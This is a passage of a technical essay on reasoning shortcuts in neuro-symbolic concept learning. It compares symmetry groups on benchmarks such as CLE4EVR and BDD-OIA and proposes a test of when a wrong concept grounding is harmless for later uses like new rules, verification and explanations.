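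With no mergers left, the only remaining ambiguity is which output means 0 and which means 1. The concepts have been recovered if the outputs are anonymous, but if they are named, the model may still call every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0. That swap would not affect the answer to whether the bits are equal, but it would make the answer to whether both are 1 unreliable.

### Which remappings a shortcut count includes

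The two definitions also give different counts of shortcuts. For a fixed rule, Bortolotti and colleagues count the remappings that give correct labels and subtract one for the identity, so XOR with an unrestricted extractor has 16 − 1 = 15 shortcuts. But with the inference layer fixed to XOR, all four relabelings satisfy a literal reading of the definition of intended semantics. The count should then be 16 − 4 = 12, which is the number of mergers.

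The paper's appendix shows where the difference comes from. When the inference layer is learned, the correction term subtracts every permitted pair, of which there are 8 for two bits. For a fixed rule, it subtracts 1, because the proof states that only the identity has the intended semantics. That claim doesn't follow from the general definition when the rule has symmetries. In effect, the proof switches from the definition for anonymous concepts to the one for named concepts. The switch is reasonable, because the result is meant to match an earlier count of ordinary shortcuts, where the concepts get their names from the rule. The formula is right under the strict definition, but the paper uses "intended semantics" for two different standards.

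The two definitions can give similar counts. The traffic rule has 26 shortcuts under the strict definition and 25 under the loose one, which excludes only the swap. But XOR with a shared extractor has one shortcut under the strict definition and none under the loose one, so the choice of definition determines whether there is a problem at all.

The identifiability theorem also needs care in that last case. Its proof assumes that only one remapping fits a given inference layer, so a loose count of 0 may not guarantee the intended semantics when several fit. For XOR, both the identity and the flip fit. Suppose that on every input, an extractor gives probability one half to the true bits and one half to their flip. For the bits 1 and 0, these are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both lead to the label 1, so the prediction is certain and the likelihood is at its maximum. Extremality doesn't exclude this extractor,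 because it applies only to combinations with different labels. But the extractor doesn't give either bit a consistent meaning, even after renaming.

Such an extractor's two outputs must depend on each other. Marconato and colleagues show that if it predicts each bit independently, an even split also gives a probability of one quarter to (1, 1), which leads to the wrong label. The same goes for (0, 0), so the correct label gets a probability of only one half. With independent predictions, maximum likelihood therefore makes the extractor put all its probability on either the true bits or the flipped ones.

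## How much of the ambiguity in benchmark rules is symmetry

Saying that concepts are recovered "up to symmetry" means little without specifying which relabelings count as symmetries, because different choices give different answers for the same rule.

### Three groups of relabelings

Suppose an image shows two objects, each red or blue and each small or large. The rule accepts the image if the objects have the same colour, whatever their sizes. It accepts eight of the 16 combinations of concept values, because there are two choices for the shared colour and four for the sizes. We call these eight combinations solutions. We call each slot for a concept value, such as the first object's colour, a position.

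Takemura and colleagues apply the same permutation of values at every position. This requires all positions to share one set of values, but colours and sizes have different values. One workaround is to number the values, with red and small as 0 and blue and large as 1. The only permutation besides the identity then swaps 0 and 1 at every position, which changes both colours and both sizes at once.

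Another choice is to allow one permutation per attribute type. A relabeling can then swap red and blue without changing the sizes, but it must make the same swap for both objects.

Xu mostly uses one permutation per position, so "small" and "large" can be swapped for the first object without being swapped for the second. The colours are more constrained, because swapping red and blue for only one object would turn a match into a mismatch.

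| Permitted relabelings | How many preserve the rule | Orbits of the eight solutions | Pairs that no symmetry connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permutation for all positions | 2 | four orbits of 2 | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| One per attribute type | 4 | two orbits of 4 | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| One per position | 8 | one orbit of 8 | 0 of 28 (0%) |

The last column gives the share of solution pairs whose two members lie in different orbits, which is the statistic Xu reports for real benchmarks. At 0%, symmetries can turn any solution into any other, and near 100% they can do this for almost no pairs.

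The model's architecture can help in choosing between the groups. If a single network reads the sizes of both objects, any renaming of sizes must be the same for both, which corresponds to one permutation per type. If each object has its own network, the renamings can differ, which corresponds to one permutation per position.

### Excluding pairwise swaps is not enough

Takemura and colleagues ask when a set of constraints has only one solution. In their theory, a solution is a complete dictionary that gives the reported value for each kind of image. They mostly consider one-to-one dictionaries, in which no two kinds of image get the same value. If swapping two values turns one valid dictionary into another, the solution is not unique, so uniqueness requires that the constraints rule out all such swaps.

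Takemura and colleagues show that it is not sufficient, using a counterexample with three kinds of image and three values, 0, 1 and 2. The second image's value must be one more than the first's, and the third's must be one more than the second's, with 0 following 2. The intended dictionary (0, 1, 2) satisfies both constraints, but so do (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping two values never turns one of these dictionaries into another. For example, swapping 0 and 1 in the intended dictionary gives (1, 0, 2), which violates the first constraint. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. If rock becomes paper, paper becomes scissors and scissors becomes rock, every game keeps its winner, but swapping only two of the names changes some results.

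The MNIST-EvenOdd benchmark, with its eight digit sums, has the same gap. Takemura and colleagues count 35 shortcuts there, and only one is a symmetry, the one-to-one relabeling that shifts every digit by five. It changes all ten digits, so no single swap can produce it from the correct reading. The other 34 shortcuts are mergers, which give the same value to at least two digits.

A rule without any symmetry can also allow several dictionaries. Suppose we add to the three-value example the condition that the third image's value can't be 1. Only (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0) remain. The rotation that turns the first into the second turns the second into (2, 0, 1), which is no longer valid, so the rotation is no longer a symmetry, and no symmetry explains the remaining ambiguity.

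Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions guarantee a unique dictionary, but for a given set of constraints they use a solver to search for a second valid one. Deciding whether the dictionary is unique is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. On their eight benchmarks the search took about half a second or less, although it stopped at 10,000 solutions on the largest ones. If k shortcuts remain and there are r possible values, identifying the intended dictionary takes at least log_r(k + 1) concept labels, because each label has only r possible answers. One label is enough in the rotation example.

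### Three benchmark rules

In Xu's measurements, the solutions are usually combinations of concept values that satisfy a rule or lead to a particular label, as in the example with the coloured objects. Xu therefore mostly does not count dictionaries. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, collected the three main benchmarks that Xu examines.

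Each CLE4EVR image shows two rendered objects. In the public default configuration, an image satisfies the rule if the objects match in colour, shape and material, whatever their sizes. Ignoring size, the two colours, three shapes and two materials give 12 solutions. Renaming the values of an attribute in the same way for both objects preserves every match. There are 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 such relabelings, and they can turn any solution into any other, so the unexplained share is 0%.

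Xu also tried using a single permutation for this rule, by numbering the values of each attribute from 0 and padding the shorter lists to three values. The unexplained share rose to 90.91%. Colours and materials have no real third value, so the only permutation that works, apart from the identity, exchanges 0 and 1. The 12 solutions then form six orbits of two, so symmetry connects only 6 of the 66 pairs of solutions.

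The numbering alone produces this result. In the default file, the exchange turns red into blue, rubber into metal and cubes into stars, and leaves the third shape, a toroid, unchanged. When Xu listed the shapes in reverse order, the cube stayed unchanged instead. The rule treats all three shapes alike. Takemura and colleagues did not publish the 90.91% figure, and their paper doesn't specify how they encoded CLE4EVR, so the figure is a reason to be careful about padding but doesn't correct their counts.

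The Kandinsky rule concerns three objects, each with one of three shapes and one of three colours. Two of the objects must match in both shape and colour, and the third must have a different shape. This gives 162 solutions. With one permutation per position, 81.99% of the pairs remain unexplained, mainly because symmetries of this kind exchange values rather than objects, so they cannot turn a solution in which objects 1 and 2 match into one in which objects 1 and 3 match.

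If exchanges of objects also count as symmetries, the unexplained share falls to 44.72%. Two orbits remain, because the odd object can have the same colour as the matching pair or a different one, and no renaming or reordering turns one case into the other. Whether to count these exchanges also depends on the architecture. They make sense for a model that treats the objects as an unordered set, but not for one that assigns each object a fixed place.

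On the BDD-OIA driving rule, symmetry explains almost none of the ambiguity. One of the 21 concepts, whether the road is clear, follows from four others, which leaves 20 free yes/no concepts. For each of the eight possible combinations of actions, Xu collected all the concept combinations that lead to it, which number between 294 and 812,250. In all eight cases, the only symmetry besides the identity is to flip "follow", the concept that the car can follow the traffic ahead. The rule lists "follow" as a reason to drive on, but it never changes the result, because if nothing requires the car to stop, the road is clear, and a clear road is already enough reason to drive.

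Each concept combination therefore has exactly one symmetric partner. With n solutions, the unexplained share is 1 − 1/(n − 1), which is 99.66% for the smallest set and 99.9999% for the largest. These percentages are high mostly because there are many solutions. The more informative result is that only one of the about a million ways to flip some of the 20 concepts preserves the labels. Leaving out impossible combinations, such as a light that is red and green at once, changes the unexplained share only slightly, to between 96.97% and 99.9993%.

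### Pedestrians and red lights again

The standard example of a shortcut on BDD-OIA, confusing a pedestrian with a red light, is not a symmetry of this kind. A scene with only a pedestrian and a scene with only a red light both call for "stop", but they differ in two concepts, neither of which is "follow". A relabeling that turns one scene into the other by changing values would have to flip both concepts. In a scene with both a pedestrian and a red light, it would mark both as absent, and the car would drive on.

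The same is true of the toy rule with two concepts, where flipping both values turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). The swapped grounding exchanges the two positions, which leaves (1, 1) unchanged. This exchange is a symmetry of the toy rule, but none of the three groups contains it, because they all keep the positions fixed. Under any of these groups, a purely symmetric confusion would count as unexplained.

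In the full driving rule, even swapping the pedestrian and red-light concepts would cause errors. Xu's results imply that the coded rule can let the car go when given both a red and a green light, whereas a pedestrian always makes it stop. A model with the swapped grounding would label a pedestrian at a green light as a red light and a green light together, and the car could drive on. Adding one more concept to the toy rule can therefore break its symmetry.

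### Errors of trained models

These measurements cover only the rules, so Xu also trained models to see which errors they make. In the first experiment, one small network read both digits of a pair and learned only from their sum or only from their product. Xu trained ten models for each task, each on 6,000 random pairs, and tested each model on 2,000 pairs of unseen images, 20 for each ordered pair of digits.

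The errors of interest preserve the label because the model misreads a digit but still gets the right answer. The sum models made none in 20,000 tests. The product models made 94, all when the true product was zero.

Zero is also the only product for which symmetry doesn't explain all the ambiguity. Nineteen digit pairs have a product of zero. Zero is the only digit that makes the product zero whatever the other digit is, so a symmetry must map zero to itself. The pairs therefore form three orbits: (0, 0) alone, the nine other pairs that start with zero, and the nine that end with it. Of the 94 errors, 66 stayed within an orbit, such as reading (0, 1) as (0, 3). The other 28 moved to a different orbit, usually because the model read the nonzero digit as zero too.

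Arithmetic explains this result more simply than symmetry does, though symmetry appeared to predict it. If one digit is zero, the model can misread the other without changing the product. For a nonzero product, it would have to misread both digits in a way that leaves the product unchanged. Xu simulated independent misreadings at each model's own error rates, and 99.9% of the label-preserving errors again occurred at zero. In another run, Xu changed the multiplication rule so that 7 played the role of zero, and all 33 label-preserving errors then occurred at 7. The trained models made more label-preserving errors than the simulation did, 9.4 per model against 6.2, so independent misreadings don't explain all of them.

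The 94 errors that Xu calls shortcuts are mistakes on single inputs, not a wrong reading that the model applies throughout. The models read both digits correctly in 97% of the tests. No relabeling that changes any digit preserves all the products. Suppose σ renames the first digit and τ the second, with σ(a) · τ(b) = a · b for all digits. Setting a = b = 1 gives σ(1) · τ(1) = 1, so both factors are 1. Setting b = 1 then gives σ(a) = a for every a, and setting a = 1 gives τ(b) = b for every b.

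A relabeling is safe for all labels only if it is a symmetry for each of them, and a symmetry for one label may fail for others. Exchanging 2 and 7 preserves the set of digit pairs that add up to 9, and one of Xu's models with a separate network for each digit once classified (2, 7) as (7, 2). But a model that exchanged the two digits everywhere would also read 2 + 2 as 7 + 7, which changes the sum from 4 to 14.

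The second experiment used the CLE4EVR rule, with noisy synthetic vectors in place of images. Twenty models learned only whether two objects match. On 30,000 matching pairs, they made 20,223 label-preserving errors. Every error stayed within a single orbit, which was inevitable because all the solutions of this rule lie in one orbit. The result confirms that Xu computed the orbits correctly, but it doesn't show anything about how the models learn.

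Many of these errors probably come from relabelings that a model applied consistently. The training labels didn't specify which colour is called red, so each model assigned the names by chance. Xu's count doesn't separate such relabelings from occasional misreadings. Separating them would require checking whether a model makes the same swap on every input.

### Errors that symmetry explains

Even when the unexplained share is 0%, some of the remaining ambiguity can come from mergers rather than relabeling. The clearest example is MNIST-Half, the small benchmark with the digits 0 to 4 and four sums. Besides the correct dictionary, two wrong ones fit its sums, and both are mergers. One gives the same value to 2 and 4, and the other does so for 1 and 3.

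Xu nevertheless reports 0% for this benchmark. Here the dictionaries are the solutions and the five digits are the positions, so a separate permutation for each position can change each digit's value independently and turn the correct dictionary into either merger. A single permutation shared by all positions can't turn any of these three dictionaries into another, because renaming the values can't make two digits share a value if they didn't before. Symmetry therefore fully explains both shortcuts if the group allows a separate permutation for each position, but explains neither if all positions must share one.

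A symmetric error can do harm even when it preserves every distinction. Training leaves the error in place because the symmetry means that correcting it would not improve the model's fit to the labels. For example, if a CLE4EVR model consistently calls red objects blue and blue objects red, it still recognises every matching pair, but anyone who uses it to pick out the red objects will get the blue ones.

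## A test of harmlessness: which uses, on which inputs

Whether a grounding does harm depends on how people use the concepts, as with the swapped colours in CLE4EVR. It also depends on the inputs, because misreading a combination that never occurs does no harm.

### The test

A use is anything that people or programs compute from the reported concepts after training, such as a new rule, an explanation on a screen or a formal safety check. We can write it as a function q of the concept values. Let Q be a set of uses, and let S be the set of true concept combinations on which people will rely on them. A remapping α is harmless as it stands if

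q(α(g)) = q(g) for every q in Q and every g in S.

The left side is what the use returns given the model's report, and the right side is what it would return given the true concepts.

Some groundings fail this condition only because their names are wrong. A remapping is harmless after renaming if there is a function r, the decoder, such that

q(r(α(g))) = q(g) for every q in Q and every g in S.

The decoder converts each report into concept values before the use receives them. Its only input is the report, and the same decoder has to work for every use in Q.

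Such a decoder exists exactly when no use in Q depends on a distinction that α has lost. If two combinations g and g′ in S lead to the same report, every decoder gives them the same output, so a use with q(g) ≠ q(g′) will get a wrong result for at least one of them. If no use separates combinations that share a report, the decoder can return any combination in S that leads to that report. A merger can therefore be harmless, as when an extractor that has learned only parity is used only to tell whether digits are odd.

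Predicting every training label correctly is the special case of the first condition in which Q contains only the training rule β* and S is the support. A reasoning shortcut is therefore a wrong remapping that is harmless for the training rule on the combinations that occurred in training. The second condition describes models that learn their inference layer, because that layer can do the decoding itself by computing β*(r(c)) from a report c.

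### More uses and more inputs

Every pair of a use and a combination adds one equation that α must satisfy, so adding uses or combinations can rule out remappings but never readmit them. If Q′ contains Q and S′ contains S, then every remapping that is harmless for Q′ on S′ is also harmless for Q on S. This also holds after renaming, since a decoder that works for the larger sets works for the smaller ones.

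Marconato and colleagues give a small example in which the extra uses are extra training tasks. A single extractor reads each digit separately and learns from only two pairs of images, a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2. If the labels give only the sums, 9 and 5, the extractor can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9 and the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, as long as its readings for each pair add up to the correct sum. The table shows how many readings remain as the labels give more information.

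| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit both pairs |
|---|---|
| Sum | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| All three | 1 |

The sum and the product together leave four readings, not just the intended one as Marconato and colleagues write, because neither label changes if the extractor swaps the 4 and the 5, the 2 and the 3, or both pairs. The comparison is needed to exclude these swaps because, although it is a much weaker label, it is the only one that depends on the order of the digits.

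Suppose every function of the concepts is a possible use. One such function returns the whole combination unchanged, q(c) = c, and for this use the first condition becomes α(g) = g. Without repair, α therefore passes only if it is the identity on S. After renaming, α passes exactly when it gives each combination in S a different report, so all relabelings pass and no merger does.

One use per concept is enough to reach this limit, if each use returns the value of its own concept. A screen in the car that lists the concepts behind each decision provides these uses. A car that has to explain its decisions this way therefore needs the intended grounding, even if nobody ever gives it a new rule.

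### Sixteen questions about two bits

Two bits have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 yes-or-no functions of them, few enough to test every one. The counts in this example don't come from a published paper, but they are easy to check by hand.

A function q passes as it stands if q(g) = q(α(g)) for each of the four combinations g. Exchanging the two positions swaps 01 and 10 and leaves 00 and 11 unchanged, so the only requirement is q(01) = q(10). Three values can be chosen freely, so 2³ = 8 functions pass. These are the functions whose value does not depend on the order of the two bits: the two constants, "both are 1", "at least one is 1", "they differ", and the negations of the last three.

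Flipping both bits exchanges 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. A function passes if q(00) = q(11) and q(01) = q(10). That leaves two values to choose, so 2² = 4 functions pass. They are the two constant functions, XOR, and the negation of XOR.

The merger that keeps only parity maps both 00 and 11 to 00, and both 01 and 10 to 01. It imposes the same two requirements, so the same four functions pass.

After renaming, a function passes if it gives the same output for any two combinations that share a report. The number of functions that pass is therefore 2 to the power of the number of different reports.

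| Remapping | Correct as it stands | Correct after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 16 | 16 |
| Positions exchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Both bits flipped | 4 | 16 |
| Merger that keeps only parity | 4 | 4 |

Before renaming, the flip and the merger pass on the same four functions and fail on the same twelve. Renaming makes the flip as good as the intended grounding but does not improve the merger.

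Error rates can even favour the model that loses information. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and someone wants to know whether the first bit is 1. The flipped model is always wrong, while the merged model always reports 0 for the first bit and so is right half the time. But the flipped model's answer still determines the first bit, so negating it corrects every error. No correction can recover the first bit from the merged model's answer, because that answer never changes.

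The same pattern holds across all 16 remappings that preserve the XOR label. Before renaming, nine of them pass on only four of the 16 functions. After renaming, one of these nine passes on all 16, four pass on eight, and four still pass on only four. The number of uses that fail before renaming is therefore a poor predictor of how many renaming would fix.

### Quantities that the data determine

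So far we have assumed that the remapping is known. In practice, the labels only narrow the remapping to a set of possibilities, and a developer without concept annotations doesn't know which one the model has learned.

Statisticians face a similar situation in partial identification, where the data narrow a parameter down without determining it. Suppose that 80% of people answer a survey question, and 60% of those who answer say yes. The share of the whole population that would say yes is 48% if everyone else would have said no, and 68% if everyone else would have said yes. Every value in that range is above 40%, so the data are enough to tell whether the share exceeds 40%, even though they don't determine the share itself.

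Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a function of the parameters as identifiable if it has the same value for all parameter settings that produce the same distribution of the data. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, extend the definition to any quantity someone wants to learn from any kind of observation, with or without a parametric model.

For concepts, the possible solutions are the remappings that fit the labels. If all of them are harmless for a particular use, that use is safe without further evidence about the model.

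If the extractor can compute any function and every combination occurs in training, the safe uses are exactly the functions of the label. If q depends only on the label, then q(g) = h(β*(g)) for some function h, and q(α(g)) = h(β*(α(g))) = h(β*(g)) = q(g) for every α that fits the labels. If q depends on anything else, two combinations have the same label but different values of q. The remapping that swaps them fits every label but gives the wrong value of q for both. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) proves a general lemma of the same form, in which a quantity is constant across all distributions with the same observable part exactly when it is a function of that part.

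This result is discouraging because anyone who has the label can compute such a use without the concepts. For example, the traffic rule guarantees the answer to "should the car stop?" but not to any question whose answer depends on the reason for stopping.

Restricting the extractor can make more uses safe. In MNIST-Half, one shared extractor reads every digit, and both wrong readings that fit the labels still get 0 and 1 right. "Is this digit a 0?" is a safe question for all five digits because no reading turns another digit into a 0. "Is this digit a 1?" is not safe, even though the model always recognises a 1, because one of the wrong readings turns a 3 into a 1. If the images show only zeros and ones, every question about a single digit is safe.

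The closest published precedent for the harmlessness test comes from reward learning, where an algorithm infers from someone's behaviour or choices how valuable different outcomes are to them. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent can take. Usually many reward functions fit the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce and g(R) for the result that someone wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if

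f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*),

where R* is the true reward function and R′ is the learned one. For instance, someone who only wants to know the best way to act can use any reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal.

Skalse and colleagues also order uses, showing that a use tolerates at least as much ambiguity as any other use whose result is enough to compute it. This also saves work with concepts, because a developer needs to check only the most detailed uses. For example, a grounding that always gives the right total number of hazards, pedestrians and red lights also gives the right answer to all eight yes-or-no questions that depend only on that total.

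Their guarantees also depend on the inputs. Suppose an action leads to place A or place B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching either place gives the same average as a reward of 0 for A and 2 for B. Many of the data sources they study reveal only such averages. But in a new environment where the action always leads to A, it earns 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with these data sources, the learned average reward for an action can be any number wherever the probabilities of its outcomes have changed. This strong form of the result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. Concepts have the same weakness outside the support, where the labels don't constrain α.

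An extractor can also indicate on each input which answers the labels determine. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf do this by averaging its output over the group of relabelings that preserve the label:

p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ_σ p(σ⁻¹(c) | x),

where σ runs over the relabelings in the group G, and |G| is their number. With XOR and a shared extractor, the group consists of the identity and the flip of both bits. If the extractor reports (1, 0) with certainty, the average gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of one half each. The bits still certainly differ, and "both are 1" is still certainly false, but "the first bit is 1" now has a probability of one half. If the extractor reports (1, 1) instead, the average is split between (1, 1) and (0, 0), and "both are 1" becomes uncertain too. The same use can thus be safe on one input and unsafe on another.

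The averaging never changes the label probabilities and needs only one trained model, but it covers only the relabelings in the chosen group. In MNIST-Half, where both wrong readings are mergers, averaging over digit permutations would leave the model's confidence in a wrong reading unchanged. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf say their formula is exact only for genuine symmetries, and suggest ensembles of models for the remaining cases.

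### When nobody knows the future uses

One objection to this test is that it requires Q to be known. A main reason to learn concepts is that people can reuse them later in rules nobody has written yet, and a certificate for today's uses may not hold for those rules.

One reply is to list the uses anyway and certify the model for those. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, think that in reward learning people almost always know the intended use in advance. That is plausible for a learned reward, which usually has one use, but less so for a concept like "pedestrian", which an engineer may put into any number of rules. To cover more than functions of the label, the certificate also requires some knowledge of α or a restricted extractor.

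Lazzati and Metelli also object that Skalse and colleagues' condition is hard to check outside simple cases and gives only a yes or a no, so a use with a tiny worst-case error fails just like one with a huge error. They propose computing the loss under every solution that fits the data and choosing the output whose worst loss is smallest.

The XOR task with a shared extractor shows what this adds. The model has learned either the true bits or their flip, and nobody knows which. Suppose again that the four combinations are equally common. The smallest worst-case error rates, which can also be checked by hand, are as follows.

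| Question | Best strategy without knowing the grounding | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Do the bits differ? | Use the report | 0% |
| Are both bits 1? | Always answer no | 25% |
| Is the first bit 1? | Guess at random | 50% |

The yes-or-no test fails both of the last two questions, although one is much less risky than the other. For "are both bits 1?", using the report directly is wrong on 0% of the inputs if the model has learned the true bits and on 50% if it has learned their flip. Always answering no is wrong on 25% in either case, so it has the lowest worst-case error even though it is not fully correct under either grounding. Lazzati and Metelli similarly find that the most robust reward function need not fit the data.

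Their method still requires someone to specify a use. If the use is not yet known, they suggest making the reward function itself the target and measuring how far the learned function is from the true one. The equivalent for concepts is to require the identity, so that each learned concept equals the intended one. A model that meets this requirement on S is harmless for every use on S, including unforeseen ones, and needs no decoder.

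However, the identity is hard to guarantee. Marconato and colleagues point out that in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires annotations for all possible combinations of concepts, because a flexible extractor can fit the annotated combinations and still get the others wrong. With the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, that would be about two million combinations. Requiring the identity also rejects harmless groundings, such as one that confuses two kinds of obstacle when every rule treats them the same.

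A weaker requirement, which suits anonymous concepts well, is that the model preserve every distinction between concepts. A decoder then exists for every future use, so people can decide on the uses later.

An unintended grounding is riskier when people use the concepts by name. A decoder helps only if someone applies it before relying on the names, and it may be impractical. A short list is enough to decode concepts that are merely out of order or negated, but if the model has shuffled whole combinations of 21 concepts, the decoder could need a table with two million entries. Finding the right decoder also takes information that the labels don't provide. And a model that keeps all the training combinations apart may still merge new ones.

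Marconato and colleagues take a position between these demands in their advice to developers on choosing a remedy. They say that some shortcuts affect later performance more than others. The type of obstacle on the road may never affect the decision, they say, but a model must distinguish pedestrians from red lights to work on new tasks. They recommend using concept annotations for high-stakes distinctions.

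This amounts to a forecast of Q, and it can be wrong. The type of obstacle doesn't matter while the car stops for all of them, but it would matter under a later rule that lets the car drive over a plastic bag and not over a rock. If the model had only swapped the names of bags and rocks, an engineer who noticed could correct them in the new rule, but if it had merged the two, the extractor would have to be retrained before anyone could use the rule.

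When future uses are uncertain, it therefore seems sensible to require the identity mapping for concepts whose names people already rely on, and to preserve as many other distinctions as the budget allows. Some mergers will remain, which is acceptable as long as someone records them and checks the record before writing a new rule.

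## New rules and new inputs that expose a wrong grounding

A wrong grounding that fits every training label can still cause accidents after training if someone uses the concepts in a new rule, or if an input contains a combination of concepts that was not in the training data.

### An ambulance that may pass red lights

Marconato and colleagues (2023) imagine reusing a self-driving car's learned concepts in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians, so the emergency rule is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian. The table applies this rule to the swapped and merged groundings, again in the order (pedestrian, red light).

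| True concepts | Correct action | Swapped model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0): go | (0, 0): go |
| (0, 1) | go | (1, 0): stop | (0, 1): go |
| (1, 0) | stop | (0, 1): **go** | (0, 1): **go** |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 1): stop | (0, 1): **go** |

The swapped model stops at a lone red light, which causes a delay, and drives on when there is a lone pedestrian. It stops when both are present, because the swap then changes nothing. The merged model never predicts a pedestrian, so it never stops in an emergency.

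Exchanging the two names makes all four of the swapped model's actions correct. The merged model gives the report (0, 1) in three different situations, and an engineer can choose only one action for all of them. If the action is "go", the ambulance drives at pedestrians. If it is "stop", the ambulance is safe but waits at every red light, so the emergency rule has no effect.

The 27 groundings that fit the ordinary traffic rule, including the intended one, are easy to check by hand. In at least one emergency situation, 15 of them make the car drive at a pedestrian. Another eight never do, but make it stop needlessly at a lone red light. Only the remaining four get every action right. After renaming, 12 do. These are the six relabelings and the six groundings that merge only "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", which require the same action in an emergency.

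The ambulance example is hypothetical, while the 2023 paper's experiment covered ordinary driving on BDD-OIA, with about 16,000 training images and ten runs. DeepProbLog reached an F1 of 0.71 on the actions and 0.39 on the concepts. For some actions, the trained models output the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Because such a model merges different combinations, renaming its concepts could not make it safe in an ambulance if the new rule needed the lost distinctions.

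### From sums to products

The digit experiments of Marconato and colleagues come closer to a real change of rule. The training data contained only three pairs of digits, 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. One shared extractor read each digit separately. If the labels give only the sums, two readings of the digits fit them. One is correct, and the other reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4.

They trained DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, and a network with the Semantic Loss on the sums, ten times each. The Semantic Loss penalizes concepts that contradict the correct label. All three systems had a concept F1 of 0.00, as expected from a reading that gets every digit wrong. The network with the Semantic Loss is the clearest case because its label F1 was 0.995. The other two scored only 0.68 and 0.67 on the labels, roughly what a model gets if it learns two of the three sums, so ordinary training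 failures explain part of their errors.

The wrong reading gave the right answer for all three sums, but using it to multiply the same pairs gives two wrong products. The product of 0 and 1 is still right, because 1 × 0 is also 0. But 0 × 2 becomes 1 × 1 = 1 instead of 0, and 1 × 3 becomes 0 × 4 = 0 instead of 3.

Renaming the digits can't fix this, because the model predicts 1 for both 0 and 2. A lookup table from pairs of predicted digits to products would still work on the three training pairs, since their predictions, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4), are all different. It would fail on the new pair 2 and 1, because the model predicts (1, 0) for that pair as well as for 0 and 1. The table would give 0 instead of 2.

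### Adding a stop sign later

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks. Suppose a developer starts with the two-concept car and then adds a third concept, "stop sign", with the rule that the car stops for a pedestrian, a red light or a stop sign. There are now eight combinations of true concepts, and seven have the label "stop". The number of groundings that fit all labels rises from 27 to 7⁷ = 823,543.

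One of the simplest wrong groundings lets "red light" fire for stop signs as well and never uses the new concept. The labels stay correct, and if "red light" already fired for pedestrians, it now covers red lights, pedestrians and stop signs. This causes harm once the next rule has drivers stop at a stop sign and continue when the way is clear, but wait for green at a red light. A car that reports a stop sign as a red light would then wait at the stop sign indefinitely.

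The developer could freeze the first two concepts so that further training leaves them unchanged. If both are correct, the labels determine "stop sign" whenever there is no other reason to stop. They do not determine it in the other six combinations, so only 2⁶ = 64 groundings remain. But if the frozen extractor merged pedestrians with red lights, later training on its outputs could not separate them, and the developer could never teach the system the emergency rule.

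If the extractor is not frozen, labels from emergencies can teach it to detect pedestrians, but they may also change what "red light" means. A program adjusted to the old outputs, for instance to warn passengers whenever "red light" fires, would then stop warning them about pedestrians after the update.

Marconato and colleagues point to an earlier continual-learning method that combines concept annotations with concept rehearsal, in which the model practises old concepts while it learns new tasks. The annotations matter because rehearsal alone would preserve a wrong grounding just as well as a correct one.

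### Proofs about concepts

Formal verification tries to prove that a system has a property in every case. Neuro-symbolic verification lets engineers state such properties in terms of concepts. In the 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues give the example of checking that a vehicle always stops when a pedestrian is on the road. They warn that a wrong grounding undermines the result.

For the ambulance, the property could be that the vehicle stops whenever the pedestrian concept is 1. The emergency rule guarantees this, so the proof succeeds for the intended, swapped and merged models. But the swapped ambulance still drives at a lone pedestrian, and the merged one drives at every pedestrian. The proof is correct, but it is about the concept the model reports, and people will read it as a statement about what happens on the street.

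The property holds for the merged model only because the pedestrian concept is never 1, which makes the property vacuously true. An engineer can catch this by also checking whether the concept is ever 1. That check doesn't catch the swapped model, because its pedestrian concept is regularly 1 at red lights.

The problem is worse if engineers use the swapped extractor as a pedestrian detector to check a different driving system. A correct ambulance drives through a red light in an emergency with no pedestrian present, and the check would count this as driving at a pedestrian. A dangerous ambulance that stops at every red light and for nothing else would pass the check.

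### Explanations

The concepts that lead to a decision can also explain it. Under the ordinary traffic rule, the two wrong groundings produce the following explanations for stopping.

| On the street | Swapped model's reason | Merged model's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red light only | pedestrian | red light |
| Pedestrian only | red light | red light |
| Both | pedestrian and red light | red light |

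Every stop is correct, but the swapped model gives the wrong reason for two of the three. Exchanging its two concept names corrects both reasons. The merged model's reason is right for a lone red light, wrong for a lone pedestrian, and incomplete when both are present. The most precise explanation it could accurately give is "there was a pedestrian or a red light", which only repeats the rule.

How often a passenger would notice a wrong reason depends on the traffic. Marconato and colleagues list 5,381 red lights and 163 people in the BDD-OIA annotations. If these were the only reasons to stop and never occurred together, the merged model would give the right reason for 97% of its stops and the wrong one for the 3% with a person on the road. A passenger who checked a few dozen explanations might reasonably come to trust them.

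### Correcting one concept by hand

Some systems let a person overwrite a concept and then recompute the decision. Bortolotti and colleagues list this as one of the uses that shortcuts affect. Under the traffic rule, correcting a concept to its true value can make the decision worse.

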